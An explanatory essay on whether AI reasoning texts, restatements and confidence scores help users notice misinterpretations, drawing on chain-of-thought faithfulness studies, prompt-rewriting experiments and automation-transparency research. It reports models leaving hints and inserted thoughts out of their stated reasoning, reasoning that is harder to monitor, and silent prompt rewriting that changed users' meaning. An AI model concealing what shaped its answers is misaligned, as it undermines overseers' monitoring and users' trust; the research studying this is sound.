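The other test alters the reasoning text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut each text short after every sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer at that point. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, or none, the rest of the text probably didn't contribute to it. They also planted mistakes. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the share owning at least four is 7.2%. The researchers had another model change the 24% to 20%, then let the original model continue from there. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%, so in that case the text did determine the answer.

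Lanham and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning often made no difference to its final answer. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, but on algebra word problems it did so more than 60% of the time. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a larger model's answer less often than a smaller model's. They suspect that a model relies less on its reasoning text when it can already answer confidently without it. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a later paper, points out that the size comparison comes from a single family of proprietary models.

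The two tests can give different results. A hint may influence the answer by shaping the reasoning, in which case the answer depends on the written reasoning, but that reasoning doesn't mention the hint.

### What the tests have found since 2025

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the hint test on two reasoning models with six types of hint. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The texts that didn't mention the hint were longer than those that did.

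Young repeated the test in 2026 with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted its rate better than its size did. When the hint was a suggestion the model might adopt to please someone, the average rate was 53.9%. These rates depend partly on who or what judges whether a text acknowledges the hint. In earlier work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates almost 13 percentage points apart.

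A user who reads only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements that appear in the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, Young found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of the answers that followed.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a similar gap. Researchers inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" directly into the models' reasoning. The insertions changed the answers, but the models seldom disclosed them. DeepSeek-R1 did so 35.3% of the time when the inserted reason was plausible and 5.1% when it was extreme. A model's explanation can therefore omit text that affected its answer, which is a reason to prefer reasoning written during the work to an explanation requested afterwards.

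Newer models aren't necessarily easier to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether an incomplete text can still expose an error

Researchers disagree about what follows from these results. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) objects to treating reasoning texts as explanations of how a model works, and estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using these texts treated them that way. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that leaving something out is different from misrepresenting it. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of simultaneous operations, so any readable account has to leave some of them out.

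To support this, the researchers applied other tests to texts that had failed the hint test. In many settings, more than 20% of these texts mattered to the answer, which changed when the text was replaced with three dots. The researchers also generated many texts per question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned it reached nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the two others. For hints hidden in formatting, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

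A user normally sees only one text, so that 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. If each text independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 did would be 1 − 0.87<sup>16</sup>, or 89%.

For displayed interpretations, however, it matters whether the reasoning text omits an influence or misrepresents the interpretation used. Suppose the manager's earlier message about revenue led the model to favour revenue, and the reasoning text reads "Best probably means revenue" without mentioning that message. The text would fail the hint test, but she could still see what she needs to correct. The danger is text that reads "count the orders" before an answer that ranks customers by value. Low acknowledgement rates show that such a mismatch is possible, because the stated reasons needn't be the ones the model acted on, but they don't measure how often it occurs.

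The best evidence that imperfect texts are useful comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Researchers gave models maths problems that they couldn't solve on their own, along with clues to the answers. The problems weren't multiple choice, which ruled out lucky guesses, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to work out.

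When a clue was too complicated to use without writing out some reasoning, the text almost always showed the steps or mentioned the clue. The researchers found only three plausible exceptions in 21,272 runs. The text can be dishonest about where a calculation came from and still let readers follow it. In an example METR invented, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model falsely claims to have dreamt that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23.

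METR also had a second model read the first model's reasoning and judge whether it had used a clue, without showing the second model the clue. The second model correctly identified 99.3% of the runs in which the first had used a clue and 96.2% of those in which it had not. It did about as well with clues so simple that the first model never needed to reason about them.

A model can take "best" in the manager's request to mean highest revenue without writing anything about that choice. But to rank dozens of customers from a pasted list of orders, it will probably have to write out some of the sums, which will show that it is adding up order values even if no sentence defines "best". If it is given only four customers and their totals, it may not need to write out any working, and the text could then state an interpretation the model didn't use.

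METR's result is limited as evidence about people because the reader was another model, using instructions that researchers had refined for the task. It was also looking for the use of a clue rather than a misunderstood word. METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models being tested rely on the clues, which they otherwise often ignored. Whether users read reasoning texts at all is a separate question, as is whether a display drawn from activations would be more faithful.

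### Summaries in place of the reasoning

All of these tests use the model's original reasoning, which users of many products never see. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that models such as o3 and o4-mini produce an internal chain of thought, which users see only in summarised form "for safety". OpenAI's later guide, *Reasoning models*, says that GPT-5.5 also reasons internally before it responds. The original reasoning is available for gpt-oss, a model that developers can run themselves, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the company's hosted models will not offer it "for the time being".

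A summary can be unfaithful by accurately condensing reasoning that didn't produce the answer, or by omitting reasoning that did. For example, "Best probably means revenue. The amount column holds order values, so add those up" might become "Calculating the top customers", which is accurate but doesn't tell the manager that the system took "best" to mean revenue. The hint test and the cutting test detect this omission only if researchers apply them to the summaries too.

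Sometimes a model returns no summary of its reasoning. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* describes this as known behaviour for o3 and o3-pro, particularly when a request includes tools, which let the model act as well as answer. The reply adds that OpenAI had improved the process for its GPT-5 models.

### Rewritten prompts that users don't see

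The opposite problem arises when the system acts on an interpretation it doesn't display. The user sees only her own words and assumes the system is acting on them.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured what this can cost. In December 2023, they asked people to reproduce a target image as closely as possible by writing prompts for an image generator. Each participant got one of 15 images and had 25 minutes to submit at least 10 prompts, with an $8 bonus for the top fifth. The analysis covers 1,893 people, randomly divided between three systems:

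| System | What happened to the user's prompt |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | The older image model received it unchanged |
| DALL-E 3, verbatim | A hidden instruction told GPT-4 to leave it alone before passing it to the newer image model |
| DALL-E 3, revised | GPT-4 rewrote it before passing it on, which was the default |

Participants did not know that a system might rewrite their prompts. The screen showed a history of their typed prompts next to the resulting images, so participants in the revised condition were comparing each image with text that the image model had never received.

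Jahani and colleagues generated ten images from every prompt and used software to score their similarity to the target. People whose prompts went to DALL-E 3 verbatim scored 0.0164 higher than those with DALL-E 2, about a fifth of a standard deviation. When GPT-4 silently rewrote the prompts first, the advantage fell to 0.0069, a reduction of 58% (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The researchers inspected the revised prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

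Rewriting also makes it harder for users to learn from results. When the researchers ran prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, they got only about half of the verbatim group's improvement. The rest came from participants adapting their prompts to the newer model, mostly by trial and error. Someone who adds "seen from the left" and gets a worse picture can normally learn something about the effect of those words. But if GPT-4 has also changed the lighting in her prompt, she may blame the wrong phrase.

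The task was unfavourable to rewriting, since participants wanted a specific picture and GPT-4 added detail meant to make pictures more attractive. Someone who types "a nice birthday card" may welcome that detail. But the hidden instruction did not stop all rewriting in the verbatim condition, so rewriting may have hurt results in this task more than the experiment measured. No group could read the revised prompts, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss participants would have recovered by seeing them.

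According to OpenAI's current documentation for image generation, the system returns the revised prompt to the developer's program, as in the example of the otter's scarf. People using that program see the revised prompt only if the developer chooses to display it.

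## Whether people notice a wrong interpretation: research on automation transparency

Even a faithful display helps the manager only if she notices when the interpretation it shows is wrong. Researchers in human factors, the field concerned with how people work with machines, have long studied a similar problem among pilots, plant operators and people who direct drones. They developed the design principle of *automation transparency*, which is to show operators an automated system's goals, reasoning and expected results in the hope that they will know when to rely on the system and when to overrule it.

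### Judging advice and judging an interpretation

In a typical experiment, a computer recommends one of two options and is sometimes wrong. Participants see either little more than the recommendation or a fuller account of how the computer reached it, and then accept or reject the recommendation. The manager is in a similar position because the system is usually right, checking takes effort, and the display is supposed to help her catch its mistakes.

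But the experimenter sets the same goal for the operator and the computer, and the computer's mistakes are in calculation. It may fail to account for a storm on a drone's route, but it never misinterprets the operator's request. To find a mistake, the operator has to compare the explanation with a map or a table. The manager only has to compare the display with her own intention, so she should notice a mistake more easily, as long as she has an intention on that point. If she has never thought about refunds, "refunds not subtracted" won't strike her as wrong.

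Most of these experiments also don't separate detecting an error from correcting it. When there are only two options, anyone who rejects the wrong one has chosen the right one, but the manager would still have to say what she wants after rejecting a wrong interpretation.

We therefore can't use these experiments to estimate what share of misinterpretations users would catch, but they can show whether people who see more of a system's reasoning use it to find mistakes or just become more willing to agree with the system.

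### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments use the situation-awareness-based transparency (SAT) model. Situation awareness means knowing what is going on, what it means and what will probably happen next. The model divides what a machine can show into three corresponding levels. The second column below gives the summary of each level from Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. The third gives an example from van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, and the last applies the levels to the manager's request.

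| Level | What the machine shows | Autonomous machine in a squad of soldiers | Database system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goals, intentions and proposed actions | Its current resources | "Finding the two customers with the highest total order value, 1 July to 30 September" |
| 2 | The reasoning behind them | Its priorities while following the squad | "'Best' probably means value, because your last question was about revenue" |
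| 3 | The outcome it projects, and how uncertain that is | The effect on its future resources | "The list may include customers who later got large refunds" |

A displayed interpretation is mostly Level 1 information. The experiments usually tell every operator what the machine is trying to do (Level 1) and vary the other two levels. They are therefore closer to testing what happens when a designer adds an explanation of the system's reasoning to a restatement than to testing the restatement itself.

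### What 131 students did with a fallible adviser

The clearest results come from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), in which 131 students sent uninhabited vehicles on search missions. For each mission, they had to choose the better of two vehicles based on how fast each would arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. The importance of these three factors varied by mission, and conditions along a vehicle's route could raise or lower its scores on them. A decision aid called the Recommender labelled its choice Plan A and the other vehicle Plan B. It was right 75% of the time, and the students knew it was "only reasonably reliable".

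Every student completed 100 missions with each of two displays. The low-transparency display showed how much weight the Recommender gave to each capability. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each capability, with bar graphs of how it had calculated the scores. If the Recommender had left out a factor on the route, that factor's symbol was missing from the graph, and if it had miscalculated a factor's effect, the graph showed the wrong number. A student could find either mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

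In a tenth of the missions where the advice was correct, the Recommender had still made an error too small to change the answer, so students who rejected Plan A every time they spotted an error would sometimes have been wrong.

Each decision had one of four outcomes, which researchers name using signal detection theory:

| | Student accepts Plan A | Student chooses Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A is correct | Hit | Miss |
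| Plan A is wrong | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The *hit rate* is the share of correct advice that a user accepts, and the *correct rejection rate* is the share of wrong advice that a user rejects. A "false alarm" here means accepting wrong advice, which is nearly the reverse of its everyday meaning.

Neither rate is informative alone. Someone who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate and a correct rejection rate of zero. Two further measures separate how well people can tell good advice from bad and how inclined they are to agree. With *H* as the hit rate and *F* as the false alarm rate, which is 1 minus the correct rejection rate, they are

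`d′ = z(H) − z(F)`

`c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]`

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. *Sensitivity*, or d′, is zero for someone who accepts wrong advice as often as correct advice, and rises as the person gets better at telling the two apart. *Bias*, or c, is negative for someone who leans towards accepting the advice.

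With the low-transparency display, students accepted about 86% of correct advice and rejected 72% of wrong advice. Since z(0.86) is 1.08 and z(0.28) is −0.58,

`d′ = 1.08 + 0.58 = 1.66`

`c = −½ × (1.08 − 0.58) = −0.25`

The same calculation for both displays gives:

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| d′ from these rates | 1.66 | 1.95 |
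| c from these rates | −0.25 | −0.36 |
| Published mean d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Published mean c | −0.25 | −0.39 |

The published values differ slightly because the researchers calculated d′ and c for each student before averaging them.

The increases in hits, sensitivity and agreement were all statistically clear, while the difference in correct rejections was no larger than chance would produce. Put in terms of 100 missions, the result looks like this:

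| Per 100 missions | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, out of 75 | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 25 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| Right vehicle chosen | 82.5 | 86.5 |

With transparency, students made four more correct decisions per 100, nearly all because they rejected fewer correct recommendations. They accepted about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations with either display.

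That is a real benefit. In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, the students had chosen the right vehicle about 83% of the time, so with the low-transparency display the advice seems not to have improved their accuracy. This comparison is rough because they were still learning during practice. With high transparency, they also made correct decisions about a second faster and rated the display better on workload, trust and usability. Measuring only these things would have made the display look like a success and hidden the fact that people were missing as many errors as before.

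Arithmetically, better discrimination didn't help the students catch errors because their bias also changed. If they had reached a d′ of 1.95 but kept c at −0.25, their hit rate would have risen to about 0.89 and their correct rejection rate to about 0.77. Instead they became more inclined to agree, so they improved only at accepting good advice.

The psychological explanation is less certain. A correct graph may be quick to confirm because everything on the map appears in it. One kind of error was a missing symbol, and people easily overlook omissions. The manager has the same difficulty noticing that refunds are missing from her query.

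### When agreeing more is reasonable

It would be wrong to treat the greater readiness to agree as a failure in itself. When advice is right three times out of four, someone who is unsure should usually accept it. For a person with a given d′, signal detection theory provides the bias that leads to the most correct decisions:

`best c = ln(share wrong ÷ share correct) ÷ d′`

With 25% of the advice wrong and a d′ of 1.95, the best bias for the students' scores was −0.56. Their actual bias was weaker, at −0.36, so they were still rejecting the advice somewhat too readily.

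Suppose that the manager can tell right interpretations from wrong ones as well as the students could judge advice, and that whenever she rejects an interpretation, she replaces a wrong one with a right one or a right one with a wrong one. The system misinterprets 10% of requests. Her best c is then −1.13, at which she accepts 98% of correct interpretations and catches 44% of the wrong ones. If she were more suspicious, she would catch more errors, but she would also spoil an even larger number of additional requests that the system had understood.

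If an undetected misinterpretation does five times as much harm as a spoiled request, the formula becomes ln(5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ 1.95, or −0.30. She should then catch about 75% of the errors and accept wrongly rejecting about 10% of the correct interpretations. A low detection rate can therefore mean that users are careless, that they can't tell right from wrong interpretations, or that they have sensibly decided not to worry about a few mistakes that do little harm. Only a display that raises d′ lets them catch more errors without wrongly rejecting more of the correct interpretations.

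### Labels that say how sure the system is

In the same experiment, 67 of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the recommendations were correct at exactly those rates.

Overall, the labels made no difference. Students who saw them had a hit rate of 0.89 and a correct rejection rate of 0.72, compared with 0.88 and 0.73 for those who didn't. They also weren't faster or more trusting.

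From one mission to the next, however, the labels changed behaviour:

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| d′ | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| c | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time per correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

Students agreed more readily when the Recommender was highly confident, but they were no better at judging whether it was right. They spent longer on the doubtful cases, but did not reliably judge them better. The overall rates stayed level partly because only five of the 25 wrong recommendations in each block were labelled high-confidence, so the extra errors students accepted there hardly affected the average.

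By the formula above, even someone who adjusted their bias ideally to each label would make only about 1.5 more correct decisions per 100 than someone who used one ideal bias throughout, if both had a d′ of 1.95. The researchers point out that graded warnings did help in some earlier studies where participants had a second task at the same time. Labels may be more useful to people who can't check everything.

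The 0.64 in the table is the worrying result for displayed interpretations, because users are least likely to question a misinterpretation that the system presents with high confidence. It is a separate question whether language models can provide confidence labels as accurate as these.

### More reasons, but not more checking

The 2024 result is part of a pattern. Gegoff and colleagues gave 193 people a similar task with a Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable. Everyone saw the scores for each vehicle, but only those with the high-transparency display saw how the Recommender had calculated them. Participants had to say both which plan was better and whether the Recommender's information was accurate, so accepting a plan without good reason didn't count as a hit.

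People tend to reject too much correct advice from an unreliable aid. Transparency eliminated that problem, but it did not stop people from accepting wrong advice from the aid that was usually right. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to people checking a reliable system less. This is reasonable, but it leaves them least prepared for an error when errors are rare. After a month of correct lists, the manager would have good reason to stop reading the line above them.

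People may also rely on an explanation instead of checking the advice. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), another vehicle study, found that transparency did not improve accuracy and made people check the advice less often. People checked more, and rejected more wrong advice, when a bad decision would have worse consequences for them.

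That suggests letting people ask for the explanation when they want it, on the assumption that they will pay attention to something they requested. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students and a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. Each student completed 50 missions with the low-transparency display, 50 with the high-transparency display and 50 in which they could choose the display.

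The extra information appeared without delay and barely cluttered the screen, and students could earn up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance. Even so, they chose to see it for only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, where 21 of the 88 students never opened it and 12 always did.

Being able to choose did not make students' decisions more accurate than either fixed display did. In the first experiment, hits rose from 0.88 with the fixed low-transparency display to 0.92 with the fixed high-transparency one, but d′ did not improve. Bias moved from −0.30 to −0.48, so the extra hits came from students agreeing more often. Correct rejections did not differ reliably between displays in either experiment, though in the first they were slightly higher with the low-transparency display than with either alternative.

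The first experiment, unusually, gave a six-second preview of each mission and mixed the two fixed displays together, which may have made it harder for students to learn to use the graphs. The second removed both features, and its results were closer to the earlier ones. Tatasciore and colleagues then combined six experiments on this task, including their own two. On average, high transparency increased hits, d′ and agreement with the Recommender, and made correct decisions faster, but it did not increase correct rejections. All six experiments used much the same task, mostly with students, so their agreement shows that the effect is repeatable in that setting but is weaker evidence about other settings.

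When students could choose, they asked for more information on missions that looked difficult. In the first experiment, they rated the difficulty of those missions at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 for missions where they didn't ask. The stakes of the mission did not affect whether they asked.

This is a problem for any product that hides its interpretation behind a button, as Genie does with its "Thinking steps". People will click it when they expect trouble, but the manager's request doesn't look difficult to her, so she has no reason to check whether the system misunderstood it.

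### Ships and nuclear plants

Results from other tasks are more mixed. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students used an aid called Caskade to steer a simulated ship away from collisions. The task's navigation rules favoured turning right and passing behind the other ship, but sometimes turning left was safer.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 72 students beforehand that Caskade took these rules into account, along with safety and efficiency. The students followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study that used a version of Caskade that ignored the rules. They also followed wrong advice less often (68% compared with 85%), which matters more for detection.

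This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants explanations to expose errors, and it came from a short explanation of the system's criteria before the task. But the comparison is weak because the experiment had no control group, both Caskade and the instructions had changed, and each student saw only four incorrect turn recommendations.

The second experiment had a proper control group but tested a different feature, a percentage beside each recommendation expressing Caskade's confidence. Half of the 56 students saw it. Pharmer and colleagues call this transparency, although the percentage didn't explain the recommendations. Students who saw it followed wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for those who didn't. With eight wrong recommendations per student, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the result isn't good evidence either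 way on whether the percentages did harm.

The percentages Caskade displayed also understated how much its reliability varied. On the hardest problems, it was right about 59% of the time but displayed 65–69%. On the easiest, it was always right but displayed 75–80%. A student who trusted these percentages would have inferred a gap of roughly ten percentage points, when the real gap was about 41.

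Even so, students knew something was wrong with the harder cases. Across both groups, they followed the advice on 81% of the easiest problems and 64% of the hardest. Their stated trust in Caskade was a poor predictor of whether they followed its advice. In the first experiment, the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45, so trust explained about 20% of the variation in compliance.

Students at a screen may have little reason to look hard for errors. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, by Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), examines the question in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. In that field, transparency means that operators can directly observe what the automation is responsible for, what it can do and what it is doing. According to Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, participants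 performed worst with this information as the automation became more capable, even though it helped them to trust the automation appropriately. Transparency evidently doesn't always improve performance, even in more realistic work.

### Why the reviews disagree

Three attempts to combine this research have reached different conclusions:

| Synthesis | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, published from 2000 to January 2021 | A trend towards better situation awareness and performance, without extra workload |
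| Sargent and colleagues | 81 studies | A large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed |
| Rajabiyazdi | Ten comparable studies, from a pool of 46 eligible experiments | No basis for concluding that transparency improves performance on average |

Van de Merwe and colleagues recorded whether each measure improved, stayed the same or got worse, and looked for patterns by type of task, but did not calculate an average effect. They found the most promising results when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. Over half of the experiments were military. The measures included situation awareness and workload as well as performance, but an operator can understand very well what a machine is doing and still approve the wrong plan.

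*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) reaches the most favourable conclusion. According to Pharmer and colleagues, it covered both normal operation and automation failures, and found that transparency also made people depend more on automation. Its definition of transparency included raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how the system works.

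Rajabiyazdi's criteria were stricter. Eligible experiments had to be randomised controlled trials that disclosed information about the automation and made one of a set of predefined comparisons. Rajabiyazdi then grouped them by whether the transparent version added one type of information, two, or more, so that similar experiments were compared. From one analysis of ten studies, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* reports that "we cannot conclude that, on average," transparency improves performance in comparable studies.

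Transparency may still have an effect. When there are few studies and their results vary widely, even a fairly large average can be inconclusive. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten studies find an average improvement of 0.35 standard deviations, that the true effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.6, and that each study has a standard error of 0.25. The standard formulas then give a 95% confidence interval for the average of about −0.05 to 0.75, which includes zero. The *prediction interval*, which estimates the range of the effect in one new setting, is about −1.1 to 1.8.

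The second interval is more useful than the first to a company deciding whether to add explanations to its product, because transparency could do harm in that product even if it helps on average.

Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students estimated the condition of hydraulic components with the help of a machine-learning model. It provided no evidence that showing the model's reasons improved their decisions, trust, performance or workload, but with so few participants it could easily have missed a modest effect. As of the 2023 slides, Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies in the meta-analysis or the risk that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

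The disagreement is partly about which studies to combine and partly about what counts as better performance. The second issue matters more for error detection. In the 2024 experiment, overall accuracy rose by four percentage points but error detection didn't improve, so reviewers who recorded only accuracy would count it as a success. For displayed interpretations, it would be better to pool hit rates separately from correct rejection rates, as Tatasciore and colleagues did for their six experiments.

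*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, combined 18 experiments in which machines took over different amounts of the work. As machines did more, people generally performed better while everything went well, but they understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These drawbacks were most likely once a machine moved from analysing information to selecting an action.

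A database system that chooses "total order value" and shows the manager its decision is past that point. If the system instead offers "by value" and "by number of orders" side by side, the manager makes the choice. The meta-analysis didn't study requests in ordinary language, but it gives a reason to expect users to examine two options more carefully than a decision they only have to approve.

### A clear model with unnoticed mistakes

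More information can also make errors harder to see. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its prediction from features such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Others saw the same features and prediction but not the calculation, so any difference between the groups' answers had to come from the display or from chance.

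In preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants, people who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output. Transparency is meant to provide this kind of understanding, but it didn't make people follow the model's predictions more closely.

The model's predictions for some unusual apartments were badly off, and people who saw the calculation were less able to notice and correct these mistakes. The researchers think the extra information overloaded them. Someone busy following how the model adds up its figures may not ask whether it can handle an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

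This result goes further than the vehicle experiments, where transparency usually didn't change how well people detected errors. The apartment task also rules out one explanation, that the mistakes were too hard to spot, because they were large and the clue was an odd combination of ordinary facts. But participants were still judging a prediction about the world, not whether the model had understood a request.

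A restatement such as "top two customers by total order value" contains much less information than a table of coefficients, so it is unlikely to overload the reader. Overload is a greater risk when a system shows its full SQL, a plan with a dozen steps or several paragraphs of reasoning, with the phrase that defines "best" somewhere in the middle. The manager could understand exactly how the system added up the orders and still not ask whether it should have counted them.

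## Whether it helps to state how confident the system is

A confidence score beside the restatement, as in "Top two customers by total order value (60% confident)", might get the manager to recheck the phrase that matters when the restatement alone wouldn't. But the score helps only if she knows what the 60% refers to and it is roughly accurate.

### Confidence in the meaning and in the answer

Suppose the manager pastes the quarter's orders into a chat window and types, "Add up Weir & Co's orders from 1 July to 30 September 2026, ignoring refunds." There is hardly any doubt about what she wants, but a language model adding up 38 amounts without a calculator may make a mistake. With her request for "our best customers last quarter", nearly all the doubt is about what she meant, because the database will correctly carry out whatever query it receives.

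The two kinds of confidence multiply:

`P(right result) = P(right interpretation) × P(right answer, given that interpretation)`

If the sum request has a 99% chance of the right interpretation and a 70% chance of the right answer, and the "best customers" request has the reverse, both get a score of 69%. The manager should recheck the arithmetic in one case and the definition of "best" in the other, and the score doesn't tell her which. (The formula ignores lucky cases where a wrong interpretation happens to produce the right names.)

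Some methods measure disagreement between interpretations of a request separately from instability in the answers to any one interpretation. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method of this kind called CLUES, which generates several interpretations of the request and then produces answers from each one.

### Calibration

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If a system attaches "80%" to 300 interpretations, about 240 of them should be what the users wanted. Here is an invented system that falls short:

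| Stated confidence | Requests | Interpreted correctly | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% |
| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% |

A common summary is the *expected calibration error*, which averages the gaps between stated and actual accuracy, weighting each gap by its share of requests. Here it is 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × 10, or 8 percentage points. The gap is widest for the requests where the system's stated confidence is highest, which are the ones users are least likely to check.

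A confidence score can be well calibrated and still not be useful. This system interprets 790 of the 1,000 requests correctly, so labeling every interpretation "79%" would give zero calibration error, but the score wouldn't help users tell correct interpretations from wrong ones. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, which means that confidence is higher when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Researchers often measure sensitivity with the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With ties counted as half, the badly calibrated system in the table gets 0.63, while the perfectly calibrated "79%" gets 0.5.

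### Getting a confidence score from a language model

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. When it reaches the `ORDER BY` line of the manager's query, it might give `SUM` a probability of 80% and `COUNT` 15%. A developer with access to these probabilities can see how much more likely `SUM` was than `COUNT`.

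Token probabilities are easy to misread, though. If the model has already written "Best probably means revenue" in its reasoning text, `SUM` will be nearly certain by the time it writes the query, and the probability will no longer reflect the earlier doubt. SQL can also express the same meaning in several ways, which splits the probability between them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, avoided the second problem for short trivia answers by having the model judge whether its own proposed answer was true or false and taking the probability of "true". A developer could do the same with a restatement of the manager's request.

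Asking a model how sure it is requires no access to its probabilities, but Steyvers and colleagues cite research that found this less accurate than reading the probabilities directly. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which four language models, like the human participants, tended to overestimate how well they would do on tasks such as answering trivia questions and predicting football results.

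The third method is to have the model interpret the request several times and measure how much the interpretations agree. Intent-Sim, for example, does this with *entropy*, which is zero when all the samples agree and rises as they spread out. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) ran Intent-Sim with eight samples and had the system ask a question when entropy exceeded 0.5. If seven samples interpreted a request as revenue and one as number of orders, entropy would be 0.38 (using natural logarithms) and the system would go ahead. With a six-to-two split, entropy would be 0.56 and the system would ask.

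Agreement shows only that the model is consistent. If it takes "best" to mean revenue eight times out of eight, entropy is zero, no matter how many managers mean something else. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has information about only the later film will say Johansson every time. Tang and colleagues call the range of valid answers *world ambiguity* and the part of it that a particular model can supply *model ambiguity*.

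The CircleClar method prompts the model to list plausible answers, write a more specific question for each, and answer those questions. It keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again in response to the more specific question. Most earlier detectors had done well at detecting world ambiguity, but they performed close to chance at detecting whether the model itself could give more than one answer to a question.

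Tang and colleagues suggest that a model should ask for clarification when it can supply two or more answers, answer when it has only one, and abstain when it has none. This rule is sensible given the information the model has. But if the model has only one answer because it missed the reading the user intended, it will confidently answer the wrong question.

### How often models recognise an ambiguous request

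Language models identify ambiguous questions much more often than they ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also flagged many clear ones. When asked to answer the questions, the models nearly always answered without seeking clarification. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less often, perhaps because a question looks answerable when the text contains an answer. When the task was to judge ambiguity, the passages mainly reduced mistaken flags on clear questions and didn't help the models identify ambiguous ones.

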